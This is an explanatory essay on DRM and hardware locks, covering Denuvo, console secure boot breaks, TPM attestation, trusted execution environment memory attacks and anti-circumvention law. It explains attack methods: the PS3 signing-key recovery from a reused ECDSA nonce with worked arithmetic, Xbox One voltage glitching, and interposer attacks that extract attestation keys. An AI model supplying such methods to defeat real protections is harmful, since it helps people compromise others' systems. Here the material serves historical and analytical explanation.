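Irdeto said at the end of March 2026 that it was working on stronger versions of Denuvo that would not slow games down, and that it would not move Denuvo below the operating system to fight the hypervisor. Denuvo runs as an ordinary application, so one of the people releasing bypasses argued that it could never properly detect something running underneath Windows. That may be too strong, because a hypervisor's imitation takes time and a program can check for the delay, though the hypervisor can also falsify many of the clock readings. Going deeper into customers' machines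 would have made hypervisors easier for Irdeto to detect, but it would also have been the kind of intrusion that embarrassed Sony BMG.

In September the company filed a lawsuit in California against an anonymous cracker known as voices38, under the American law against circumvention, over 26 games. Voices38 makes cracks of the older kind, which alter each game and leave Windows' defences on, and had released five in one day that month. Van der Sar notes in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that the list of games was out of date by the time the company filed it. He adds that a judgment could be useful even against an unidentified defendant, because it would make accounts and download links easier to remove.

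The suit also seems to have frightened a group known for hypervisor bypasses. The group had reportedly shut down by 28 September, and one member cited legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). Its closure removes a supplier of bypasses, but other people can still read the published explanation of the method.

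In October the court let the company demand account records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which owns Steam. Discord had only a deleted username, with no email or internet address. Reddit filed eleven objections and handed over nothing. Valve produced records for seven accounts, whose billing names differed and whose billing and login data came from countries including Germany, Brazil, India and Kazakhstan. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that in late November the company asked for another 90 days to find its defendant. A few days earlier, Voices38 had released a crack for another new game, Phantom Blade Zero.

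### Putting a value on delay

A simple way to value a lock is to multiply the revenue it protects each week by the number of weeks it holds, then subtract what it costs paying users. The revenue at stake falls quickly after release, so the weeks have to be added up separately. Take a game that would earn $50 million if nobody ever cracked it, and apply Volckmann's estimates:

| Time of the crack | Revenue lost | Saved, compared with a crack in release week |
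|---|---|---|
| Release week | $10 million | nothing |
| Six weeks after release | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Twelve weeks after release | almost nothing | about $10 million |

The lock protects about $1.25 million a week for the first six weeks, about $400,000 a week for the next six, and very little after that.

Now suppose the game has a million buyers, and the average buyer would have paid $3 to be rid of the activation limits and online checks, a total cost of $3 million. Before Irdeto's fee, a lock that holds for six weeks then produces a net gain of $4.5 million for the publisher and buyers together, while one that pirates bypass on release day produces a net loss of $3 million. The publisher may not count the $3 million, since buyers bear that cost unless they stay away or demand refunds, so it can profit from a lock that costs its customers more than it saves the publisher.

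After twelve weeks the lock protects almost no revenue but still inconveniences buyers, so the publisher's interests are much closer to theirs. According to TechSpot, publishers including Ubisoft, Electronic Arts and Square Enix have removed Denuvo from games some months after launch. Removal may also save them money, since some reports say Irdeto charges per month or per activation.

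## Devices that run only approved programs

The publisher of a PC game can remove its lock after a few months, but a console maker needs one that lasts for years. Console makers typically sell the machine for less than it costs to build and earn the money back on games, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of a talk by Microsoft's Tony Chen. They lose money on an owner who plays only copied games or who buys the console as a cheap computer. Unlike Denuvo's makers, they design the hardware, so they can control what runs on it from the first instruction.

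### A chain of signatures

Secure boot is a chain of checks. When the owner switches on the device, the processor first runs the boot ROM, a small, unchangeable program that the manufacturer built into the chip. The boot ROM finds the next program in ordinary storage, checks its signature and starts it only if the signature is valid. That program checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system, which checks each game or app. According to a lecture at UT Austin, starting in a known good state is often not enough to keep a machine secure while it runs.

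A valid signature shows who approved a program but not whether the program has flaws. Suppose version 3 of a console's operating system has a flaw that lets owners run unapproved programs. The maker can fix the flaw in version 4, but the signature on version 3 is still valid, so an owner could reinstall version 3.

One-way fuses prevent a device from running older versions of its software. A fuse is a tiny link in the chip that the processor can burn out but never restore. An update to version 4, for example, burns the fourth fuse, and from then on the start-up code rejects any version numbered below the count of burnt fuses.

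A maker can use updates and fuses to repair everything in the boot chain except the boot ROM, so a flaw in the ROM lasts as long as the chip.

### The first Xbox

Microsoft built the first Xbox, launched in 2001, mostly from standard PC parts. According to Michael Steil's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (2005), the company wanted to prevent people from running Linux, running unlicensed programs and playing copied games. Steil was trying to do the first of these himself, as part of the Xbox Linux Project.

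The best place for the boot ROM was inside the processor, but a custom processor would have cost far more, so Microsoft put the 512 bytes of code and a decryption key in a support chip. Whenever the console started, the code and key travelled unencrypted to the processor over a very fast connection on the circuit board. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, then a PhD student at MIT, built a device that could read the data on that connection. A former employee told the hackers that Microsoft's developers had thought nobody could do this.

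A proper signature check did not fit into the boot ROM's 512 bytes, so the ROM decrypted the next program and compared its last four bytes with a fixed value. This can detect tampering if the cipher garbles everything after an altered byte. An early version of the boot ROM used such a cipher, RC5, but the finished console used RC4, which decrypts each byte independently. Anyone with the key could therefore change the program and still pass the check, as long as the last four bytes stayed the same.

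Microsoft scrapped thousands of finished chips and made new ones with an extra check, based on a cipher called TEA. A standard textbook warned against using TEA for this purpose. The Xbox Linux Project extracted the new boot ROM two weeks after the revised consoles appeared, using a feature that Intel's processors had kept for compatibility with 1980s PCs.

Programs that Microsoft had approved also had flaws. Several games mishandled saved-game files, so hackers could take over the console with a doctored file. They used this to replace two font files belonging to the dashboard, the console's main menu. The dashboard checked all its data files except the fonts, and the code that read the fonts had a flaw. Once the fonts were replaced, the console ran the hackers' code every time it started.

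Microsoft fixed the flaw in the dashboard, but owners reinstalled the old version. Microsoft then blacklisted that version, but a second approved program had the same flaw. When Microsoft blacklisted that too, hackers found a third, on the discs of games that used Microsoft's online service. Blacklisting it would have stopped those games from working. A fuse would not have helped much either, because Microsoft had promised that the discs containing the flawed program would play.

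Steil blames several of the 17 mistakes on cost-cutting and others on not reading data sheets or textbooks. He calls the security system "a complete failure" and argues that a maker should either make an attack impossible or not bother, because obstacles don't slow hackers down much. Volckmann's estimates for Denuvo suggest instead that delay alone can be worth paying for.

Steil's point about motives is more persuasive. Linux users, hobby programmers and pirates had little in common, but the same lock shut them all out, so they shared their discoveries. He notes that Linux hackers never attacked the PlayStation 2, on which Sony officially supported Linux.

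### The PlayStation 3 and its missing Linux

The PlayStation 3 (2006) could also run Linux at first, though without access to the console's 3D graphics. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow compared it with other locked devices. bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), in *Console Hacking 2010*, the slides of their talk, give these times, among others:

| Device | Launched | Time until somebody broke the lock |
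|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days |
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day |

For most of the devices, the group listed running Linux or homebrew (programs that hobbyists write) as the hackers' purpose, and piracy as a side effect. They thought the PlayStation 3's lock had lasted because the console let owners install Linux. The lock was broken only 12 months after Sony launched a slimmer model without that option in 2009.

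The sequence of events fits this explanation but also suggests another. Early in 2010 George Hotz, already famous for unlocking iPhones, used Linux on the console to take control of its hypervisor by briefly disturbing the memory electrically. Sony then issued an update that removed Linux from the older consoles as well. By the autumn a USB device called PSJailbreak let people play copied games, and when Sony repaired the flaw it exploited, owners used a leaked service program to return to the older software.

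The Linux option probably kept skilled people content, but it also gave one of them a place to start. A member of fail0verflow wrote in a comment on Slashdot (2010) that about ten months before the talk, outsiders knew practically nothing about the console. That would date most of the serious work to the months around the removal of Linux. But the group had an interest in this conclusion, because its members wanted to run their own programs.

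### A random number that was always the same

The talk's main result was that anyone could calculate the secret keys with which Sony signed software. Sony used a standard method called ECDSA. To sign a program, the maker needs four numbers besides a large public number *n*:

- *d*, the secret key;
- *z*, which anyone can compute from the program by hashing it;
- *k*, a secret random number that the maker must choose afresh for each signature;
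- *r*, which the maker calculates from *k*.

The maker then computes

s = (z + rd)/k mod n

and publishes *r* and *s* as the signature. An outsider who has one signature has one equation with two unknowns, *d* and *k*, and can't solve it.

Sony used the same *k* every time. Two signatures therefore had the same *r*, and gave two equations with the same two unknowns:

s₁ = (z₁ + rd)/k and s₂ = (z₂ + rd)/k

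Subtracting one from the other removes the term with *d*:

s₁ − s₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/k, so k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂)

With *k* known, the first equation gives the secret key:

d = (s₁k − z₁)/r

An example with small numbers shows that this works. Let n = 23, d = 7, k = 5 and r = 3, and let the two programs have z₁ = 4 and z₂ = 10. Dividing by a number modulo 23 means multiplying by its inverse. The inverse of 5 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23.

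- The first signature has s₁ = (4 + 3×7)/5 = 25/5 = 5.
- The second has s₂ = (10 + 3×7)/5 = 31/5. Since 31 leaves a remainder of 8, this is 8 × 14 = 112, which leaves 20.

An outsider sees only the values of *r*, *z* and *s*, and calculates:

- k = (4 − 10)/(5 − 20) = 6/15 = 2/5 = 2 × 14 = 28, which leaves 5.
- d = (5×5 − 4)/3 = 21/3 = 7.

Real keys have dozens of digits, but the calculation is no harder for a computer. The mistake is also easy to spot, because the same *r* appears in every signature.

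Sony never had to release its signing key, but others could work it out from the signatures. Four days after the talk, Hotz published the console's root key, which let anyone sign any program as if Sony had approved it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). According to bushing and colleagues, Sony could neither update nor revoke the earliest programs in the console's chain, so it could not repair the chain on consoles it had already sold.

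### The Xbox One

Microsoft designed the Xbox One (2013) assuming that the owner would attack it with tools. Microsoft trusted only the processor, because its circuits are so small that altering them costs too much, and treated everything read from the disks, the flash storage and even the main memory as a possible forgery.

A separate security processor managed start-up and the fuses used to block older software. Each key was available only during the stage that needed it. According to 3mdeb, Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, which is a much more modest goal than Steil's "impossible".

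The layers above the boot ROM were also replaceable. Microsoft signed each one separately and changed the keys between versions, so someone who broke one version could not decrypt the next, according to *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a talk by the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen. Only the boot ROM had to be right the first time. It had about 19 kilobytes of executable code and paused for random intervals to make attacks harder to time.

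Gaasedelen showed at the RE//verse conference in March 2026 how he had broken the Xbox One's security. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* explains that he briefly dropped the chip's supply voltage at two chosen moments, which made it carry out some instructions wrongly. The first error left the memory protection off, and the second made the chip run his data as a program. Each worked about once in a hundred tries, so both worked together about once in 10,000, and finding the right settings took millions of restarts. The attack gives control of every later stage of startup, and Microsoft can't repair the consoles.

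Gaasedelen first ran his own code in the Xbox One's boot ROM at most about eleven and a half years after the console went on sale. Kotaku (2026) gives the release date as 22 November 2013, and ConsoleMods Wiki's *Xbox One:Scene History* records that he did it, under the name Doom, on a 12 May. That was in 2025 or earlier, since he gave his talk in March 2026. Press reports give the figure as twelve years because they count up to the talk.

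Hackers also found smaller flaws. One published in July 2024 gave control of the virtual machine where apps run, a sealed-off part of the system. But De Meo reported in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that it didn't allow piracy, and that one of its developers said it was not a jailbreak.

Gaasedelen's attack works only on the original 2013 model. Microsoft had already added protection against such glitches to the later Xbox One X, according to *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018). To repeat the attack, an owner has to open the console and attach equipment. Games decrypted this way could spread more easily than the attack if people find another machine to run them on.

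Microsoft released the Xbox One's successor in 2020. The Xbox One's lock therefore prevented piracy throughout the console's commercial life, which shows that such restrictions can be effective.

### Why it held

Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, attributes the Xbox One's resistance to attack to its hardware and the software built around it. Others think few people had a reason to attack it. The console has a developer mode that lets owners run their own apps, including emulators of old consoles. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026) says this made hacking seem unnecessary to some of the community. Commenters on Hacker News add that most of the console's games also came out on PC, where they were easier to pirate.

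The idea of developer mode was not new to Microsoft. In a comment on *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft*, bunnie Huang describes a long talk with the company's security architects about separating the protection against piracy from the checks on owners' own programs. It isn't clear whether that conversation led to developer mode.

The PlayStation 4, which came out in the same month, had no such mode and sold about twice as many units. Kotaku says people considered it jailbroken by 2016, though Chen still counted it as uncracked in 2019. Its security design was also different, so comparing the two consoles can't separate the effect of engineering from that of motive.

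Developer mode did not reach ordinary consoles until 2016, so it cannot explain why games were not copied in the Xbox One's first two and a half years. People who attacked the console found flaws in its web browser, file manager and developer mode, but none of these led to copied games. This suggests that the design did much to prevent copying. Lack of motive probably meant that fewer people tried the demanding attack on the boot ROM, and the one who succeeded seems to have been drawn partly by the console's reputation.

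### iPhones

Owners of the first iPhone had several reasons to jailbreak it (break its lock). Apple offered no way to install other companies' programs, and the phone was tied to one mobile network. Apple removed much of the first reason in 2008 by opening the App Store, and later software versions added many features that people had jailbroken their phones to get.

Apple has another way to stop owners from returning to older software. When an iPhone installs a version of its operating system, it contacts Apple's server for a signature that is valid only for that phone and that installation. Apple stops issuing signatures for an old version soon after releasing a new one. After that, only people who have not updated can use a flaw that Apple has repaired.

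In 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published a flaw in the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Apple could not repair the flaw, but its publication did not bring back the early days of jailbreaking. The attack needed a cable, and the owner had to repeat it after each restart.

Jailbreaks for new iPhones became rarer and took longer to appear, partly because the security flaws they relied on had become valuable. In 2015 a company that trades in such flaws offered a million dollars for a way to jailbreak an iPhone remotely, so a hacker who published one for free was giving up a large payment. A flaw that lets owners jailbreak their phones can also let spies break into them, which is the strongest security argument for Apple's lock.

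### Secure boot on PCs

3mdeb points out that PC security designers can usually trust the owner. Since Windows 8 in 2012, Microsoft has required makers of new Windows PCs to turn on Secure Boot, the PC version of this restriction. It is meant to stop malicious software from starting before Windows, where it could hide from every antivirus program. Most owners can switch Secure Boot off or add their own keys, and Microsoft signs a small program that starts Linux.

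The weak point has been the management of keys and old software. Dozens of companies build PCs and install keys in them, whereas the Xbox has one maker. In 2024 the security firm Binarly reported that hundreds of PC models had shipped with test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and that the secret half of one of these keys had leaked. Anyone who had it could approve malicious start-up software on the affected machines.

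A year earlier another firm, ESET, had analysed BlackLotus, malicious software that got past Secure Boot on fully updated PCs. It included an old, flawed start-up program that Microsoft had signed. Microsoft had since fixed the program but had not yet revoked the old version. Revoking it at once could have left some PCs unable to start from older installation or recovery discs. Microsoft had faced the same dilemma with the Xbox dashboard twenty years before.

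### Registered developers on Android

Android phones have long let owners install apps from outside Google's store after clicking through warnings. In 2025 Google announced that developers would have to register their identity, even if they never use its store. The requirement applies to certified devices, which ship with Google's services. F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, puts these at more than 95 percent of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

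App registration opened in March 2026. Google (2026) then set 30 September as the start date for its Android developer verification rule in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The first phase covers seven app stores, including those of Google, Samsung and Xiaomi, according to Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement*. Google plans to extend the rule to all apps on certified devices worldwide in 2027.

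Google left some ways around the registration requirement. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without paying a fee or showing a government ID. Owners can still install unregistered apps by using a programmer's tool on a computer, or through an "advanced flow" on the phone, which includes checkpoints meant to hinder scammers who talk victims through an installation.

Google argues in its *Android developer verification timeline* that registration will "remove the cover of anonymity from bad actors". Without registration, a criminal whose app Google blocks can return the next day under another name. Registration makes this harder, but criminals can still use stolen identities or pay someone to register for them. Most people will not notice the change, because Google Play registers 99 percent of apps automatically, according to Google's *Android developer verification*.

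The burden falls on the remaining developers and on rival stores. Some people have good reasons to write software anonymously, for example if their government dislikes what it does. A store that competes with Google Play now depends on a register that Google runs and could later add conditions to. Apple has even more control, since in most countries it decides which apps an iPhone owner can install and takes a commission of up to 30 percent on many sales. EU law has required it to admit other app stores since 2024, but Apple still checks and signs the apps they sell.

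Protecting against malicious software does not by itself require this much control. A PC owner can switch off Secure Boot, giving up some safety in exchange for full use of the machine. But a scammer on the phone can talk a frightened person into turning off such a protection. Google designed its advanced flow to keep that option available but make it slow to use under pressure.

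## Computers that report their software to a distant party

Secure boot makes a device check its own software, whereas remote attestation leaves the decision to a distant party. An attesting device can start whatever software its owner likes, but it records what it started and sends a signed copy of the record to any server that requests one. The server then decides whether to, for example, send a film or let a laptop onto a company network. IETF's *RFC 9334*, which describes a general architecture for such systems, gives the example of a healthcare system that withholds patients' records from any computer not known to be in a good state.

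### How the record works

Most modern PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or a protected part of the processor that does the same job. Its registers hold the record. Software can't write a number of its choice into them. It can only ask the TPM to "extend" a register:

new value = H(old value, measurement)

H is a hash function, and the measurement is a hash of the program about to start. The register begins at zero when the PC is switched on. Before starting the next program, each program in the start-up sequence measures it and has the TPM extend the register.

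In a toy version, H adds the two numbers, squares the sum and keeps the last two digits. The firmware's measurement is 17, the loader's is 42 and the operating system's is 25. Somebody then alters the loader, which changes its measurement to 43.

| Program about to start | Approved software | Altered loader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | (0 + 17)² = 289, register 89 | (0 + 17)² = 289, register 89 |
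| Loader | (89 + 42)² = 17161, register 61 | (89 + 43)² = 17424, register 24 |
| Operating system | (61 + 25)² = 7396, register 96 | (24 + 25)² = 2401, register 01 |

The operating system is the same in both columns, but the register ends at 1 instead of 96. The altered loader can give a false measurement for the operating system, but it can't remove its own measurement, which the firmware recorded before the loader ran. In the toy version, the loader could still restore 96 by claiming a measurement of 62, because (24 + 62)² = 7396. A real register usually has 256 bits, and in practice nobody can find a measurement that restores the approved value. Nothing measures the first code to run, so the record is only as reliable as the protection of that code.

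To get a report, a server and a PC go through four steps:

1. The server sends a random number that it has not used before.
2. The TPM signs this number together with a hash of its registers, using a private key that the owner cannot read.
3. The PC returns the signature, a certificate vouching for the key, and a log of the programs it started.
4. The server checks the signature and the certificate, recalculates the registers from the log, and compares the programs with its own list.

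The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report from when the PC was running approved software. The log needs no signature because a false entry would produce the wrong register value.

Sealing uses the same registers to protect files without a server. *An Overview of Palladium*, a set of Microsoft slides by LaMacchia from October 2002, describes its two operations. "Seal" encrypts a secret together with a register value. "UnSeal" returns the secret if the register has that value again, and otherwise returns an error. Safford's *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002) points out that a virus that alters the operating system therefore loses access to the sealed data. A legitimate update also loses access, unless the old software specified the new version in advance.

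### Palladium and its critics

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded an alliance in October 1999 to agree on a standard for security hardware in PCs. In its first press release, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (1999) promised that owners would keep complete control over the information on their machines.

Microsoft's own plan, Palladium, was more ambitious, adding areas of memory that even Windows could not read and protected paths from the keyboard and to the screen. *The Big Secret* (Levy, 2002) traces the plan to 1997, when Peter Biddle, Microsoft's contact with the makers of DVD drives, was looking for ways to calm Hollywood's fear of digital copying. Paul England joined him on the project, and the two later worked together on the darknet paper. By 2002 Bill Gates was saying that email and documents had turned out to be more interesting than music.

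Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, thought such a PC would help software companies and film studios and harm its owner. In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) worried most about competition. A law firm could leave Microsoft Office in 2003 by converting its files and retraining its staff. Once it had received protected documents from a thousand clients, it would need each client's permission to convert them. The firm would therefore stay with Office, and Microsoft could raise the price.

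Anderson also expected censorship. If programs take their rules from a company's server, a court can order the company to delete a document wherever it is stored. Owners could always turn the system off, but they would lose the keys to their protected files. Anderson thought they might find the consequences "simply intolerable" by 2008.

David Safford, an IBM researcher giving his own views, had already objected that an earlier edition of Anderson's text presented speculation as fact. He argued that the alliance's chip did not control what a PC ran, and that the specification contained no list of banned serial numbers. He also argued that the chip was a poor basis for copy protection, because its designers meant it to protect the owner's keys from malicious software and had not tried to make it withstand an owner who attacked it with tools. This is a good defence of the chip, but Anderson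 was mainly concerned with what companies would build on it.

### Should owners be able to falsify the report?

Seth Schoen, a technologist at EFF, wanted to keep most of the design but change attestation, the feature that reports a computer's software to a distant party. In *Trusted Computing* (2003), he argues that a PC's owner normally benefits when outsiders can't be sure what it is running. At the time, some banks' websites required Microsoft's browser, and people with other browsers set them to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Attestation would defeat this workaround and let any company with enough market power dictate its customers' software. Nobody would have to provide a report, but Schoen thought that mattered little if refusing meant losing access to the bank.

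Schoen's remedy, Owner Override, would let an owner who was physically at the machine have the chip sign register values they chose. In the toy example, an owner who had deliberately installed the altered loader could have the chip report 96. A virus could not do this because it cannot press a button on the PC, so a report would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge. An employer could still check its laptops because it owns them and would hold the override password.

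Schoen admitted that with the override, game companies could not use attestation to stop cheating, and scientific projects that run on volunteers' computers could not use it to ensure that results were honest.

An anonymous defender of the technology replied within days. *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003) compares the override to fixing the limitations of digital certificates by letting anyone forge them, and says EFF might as well ask for attestation to be removed. It also argues that Schoen blamed the wrong feature for lock-in, because a company can make files unreadable to rival programs with sealing alone. It adds that attestation might make possible services that would otherwise be too risky to offer, which could give customers more choice.

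The point about sealing seems right, but the comparison with forged certificates goes too far. A report that the owner can falsify is still useful to the owner, and to anyone who worries only that an intruder has tampered with the machine, but it is useless to someone who distrusts the owner. Schoen and the anonymous defender agreed about that. Their real disagreement was over whether PCs should offer any guarantee to people who distrust the owner.

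Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, proposed a legal solution instead. Companies would receive true reports but could reject a computer only for security reasons, so a messaging service could not exclude a rival's program that was just as safe. Bechtold recognised that companies might pass off commercial motives as security concerns.

### What reached PCs and phones

Microsoft backed away from Palladium, by then renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB), before anyone could test these arguments on it. In May 2004 CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs for it. Microsoft denied the next day that it had cancelled the project, although a product manager told eWeek (2004) that a redesign was under way.

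A year later Schoen (2005) reported that the next version of Windows, which became Vista, would not support remote attestation but would use the security chip to encrypt the hard disk. A thief could not read the disk by moving it to another computer or by starting the stolen laptop with a different operating system.

The chips spread with little further controversy. The Trusted Computing Group, the alliance's successor, says that more than a billion devices use its technology, and Microsoft made a TPM an official requirement for Windows 11 in 2021. A law firm could still stop using Office in 2008 without its clients' permission, so on PCs the worst of Anderson's predictions did not come true.

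Phones came closer to what the critics feared. Google's Play Integrity service tells an app's developer whether the app is running on a certified Android phone with an unmodified system. Many banks rely on such checks, so a customer who installs another version of Android can lose access to a banking app, even if the replacement is more secure. In 2023 Google engineers proposed a similar check for websites, which was very close to Schoen's example of the bank and the browser. They dropped the idea that year after strong objections.

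### Trusted execution environments

Attestation is easier to justify in rented data centres, where the customer has good reason to distrust the machine's owner. A hospital that processes records on a cloud company's server would normally have to trust every employee who can access the server's memory.

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor designed to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. According to Wilke (2025), the processor blocks access by all outside software, including the operating system and the hypervisor, and encrypts the memory to defend against physical attacks. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while its TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia offers similar protection on graphics chips.

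Before sending any records, the hospital asks for a report. The processor measures the software in the protected area and signs the result. If the hospital recognises the software, it sends the records in a form that only this software can decrypt. Owner Override would make the arrangement useless, because the cloud company owns the server.

Researchers had broken SGX many times before 2025, mostly with software that picked up traces of the protected data. Intel could recover from such attacks by issuing updates and new keys. Customers could then reject reports from servers that had not installed the updates.

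### The attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 exploited weaknesses that were harder to fix. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

Two of these attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, only observed data travelling to and from memory. Intel and AMD encrypt memory in a way that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text until the key changes. Suppose an address holds either 0 or 1, and an observer sees the encrypted text A7 whenever it holds 0 and 3C whenever it holds 1. The observer can then read that address without breaking the cipher. Keysight (2025) explains that WireTap built a dictionary this way, by writing known values and recording their encrypted forms on the way to memory.

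The dictionary is enough to expose a signing key. To sign a report, the processor needs a secret random number, the *k* of the PlayStation 3 calculation, and it handles this number in small pieces that each have few possible values. Someone who uses the dictionary to read the pieces can reconstruct *k* and calculate the signing key from a single signature.

Battering RAM's interposer behaved normally while the server started, so it passed the checks. It then redirected some memory addresses, which let the attacker read or replace protected data.

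| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | under $1,000 | SGX's key for signing reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | about $50 | an SGX key used in attestation; also defeated attestation on AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | keys from Intel and AMD servers, including Intel attestation keys |

The WireTap attack took 45 minutes to extract a key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. TEE.fail was the first of these attacks to work on DDR5, the memory in newer servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail extracted some of its keys from fully updated machines that Intel's system still rated as trustworthy.

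All three attacks required physical access to the server, and TEE.fail sometimes also required changes to the server's operating system. TEE.fail reported no sign that criminals had used the attack. AMD said it would not issue a fix because physical attacks on the memory connection were outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and Intel took a similar position, according to Particle News.

The manufacturers had excluded such attacks from the start, but the exclusion is hard to reconcile with how the industry describes the technology. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, says the technology is meant to shield data "even from the cloud provider itself", and the provider's staff are the people who can most easily open the server.

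### One key in one chip

A standard report does not show where the server is, so a customer cannot use it to confirm that the server is inside a large cloud company's guarded building. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home, and then sign reports about software running on another, unprotected machine. TEE.fail demonstrates a similar attack on Nvidia's system, in which work ran on a graphics chip outside the protected environment while the chip's reports still passed the checks.

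The risk is greatest where strangers supply the computers. WireTap affected Phala and Secret, two blockchain networks that use SGX to hide customers' data from the people who run the machines. Those people have physical access to the servers and may be able to profit from that access.

Attestation lets a company control a distant computer by protecting one key in one chip from the owner, rather than all the software on the computer. A single key is much easier to guard than a whole operating system. But someone who extracts the key can falsely claim to be running any software on the approved list, however well that software is written.

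Each chip has its own key, so extracting one does not compromise every other machine, whereas the AACS processing key opened every disc. But an extracted key can sign reports for many machines until somebody notices and revokes it. Privacy measures can make this misuse harder to notice. A fixed key would identify a PC to every server it reported to, so LaMacchia's slides propose that an outside company check the key once and then certify temporary ones. A server that receives only temporary keys cannot trace a thousand reports to the same chip, although the outside company might be able to.

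*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that uses only software, so an attacker may not need an interposer. The attack takes over the small security processor inside the chip and reads the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The chip also uses those keys to prove its firmware version, so someone with the seed can make an outdated chip appear fully updated.

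*TEE Anchor* (September 2026) argues that waiting for better hardware is unrealistic. The remedy for WireTap and TEE.fail is to vary the encryption each time the processor writes to memory. Intel's SGX for consumer PCs did this, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation also endorse the machines, so that customers do not rely on the chip's key alone. This could exclude a server in an attacker's house, but customers would again have to trust that organisation.

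## Laws against circumvention and laws that dictate design

A company whose lock fails can improve the next one, but it can't remove a program like DeCSS from the computers of everyone who has copied it, and it can't force rival manufacturers to build locks into their players. In the 1990s film studios, record labels and publishers therefore asked governments for laws that would punish people for getting around locks. Later they also asked for laws that would require manufacturers to build locks in.

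### The treaty and section 1201

In December 1996, governments agreed the UN World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) Copyright Treaty. It requires members to provide effective legal remedies against circumventing the technical measures that authors use to protect their rights. The treaty covers only measures that restrict acts which neither the author nor the law permits, and it does not mention tools for circumvention.

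The United States went further in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 1201 of the copyright code, which the Act added, contains three bans:

- Nobody may circumvent a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work.
- Nobody may make, import or supply a tool for circumventing such a lock.
- Nobody may make, import or supply a tool for circumventing a lock that prevents copying or another use reserved to the copyright owner.

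The second and third bans cover a tool if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if its supplier markets it for circumvention. Congress did not ban the act of getting around a lock that only prevents copying, because American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", for example for criticism or teaching. This helps DVD owners little, since the encryption that hinders copying also controls access.

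The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) quotes the legal definition, which covers a lock if, in ordinary operation, people need information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to reach the work. A lock that opens with a key or a password meets this test. Software is itself a copyrighted work, so a law written with films and songs in mind also covers tractors, hospital scanners and anything else that runs on locked software. A first offence committed wilfully and for profit carries up to five years in prison.

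### DeCSS and the watermark paper

The first big test concerned DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. In November 1999 the website of *2600*, a hackers' magazine published by Eric Corley, posted DeCSS with an article about it, and eight film studios sued. When a New York court ordered Corley to take the program down, he linked to other sites that had it, and in August 2000 the judge, Lewis Kaplan, banned the links too. Kaplan rejected the argument that CSS, the cipher used on DVDs, was too weak to "effectively" control anything, because a player needed a key, however easy the key was to find.

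Corley appealed on free-speech grounds. In November 2001 the appeal court agreed that code is speech, because programmers read it to exchange ideas, but held that Congress could regulate what code makes a machine do. It added that fair use does not entitle anyone to copy a film by the method they prefer, since a critic could still film the screen. The decision let studios use the tool ban against publishers who sold nothing. It did not apply in Norway, where prosecutors had charged Jon Johansen under a general law on breaking into data. Courts there acquitted him twice in 2003.

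In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of record labels and technology companies, offered up to $10,000 to anyone who could remove its watermarks from sample songs. Edward Felten, the Princeton computer scientist who later analysed Sony BMG's discs, and his team reported defeating all four watermarks and gave up the prize to keep the right to publish. Shortly before a conference in April 2001, the team received a letter warning that publication could lead to legal action under the DMCA, and withdrew its paper.

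In June the researchers asked a court to declare that they could publish. The record industry then said it had never intended to sue. The team presented the paper in August, and a judge dismissed the case in November because there was no longer a dispute to decide. Publication was delayed by only four months, but the case left no ruling that other researchers could rely on. Section 1201 has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but researchers may find out only in court whether they met the conditions. In 2005 Felten and his colleague Alex Halderman knew about the dangers of Sony BMG's XCP software nearly a month before the public did, but they delayed disclosing them while they consulted lawyers.

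### Garage doors and printer cartridges

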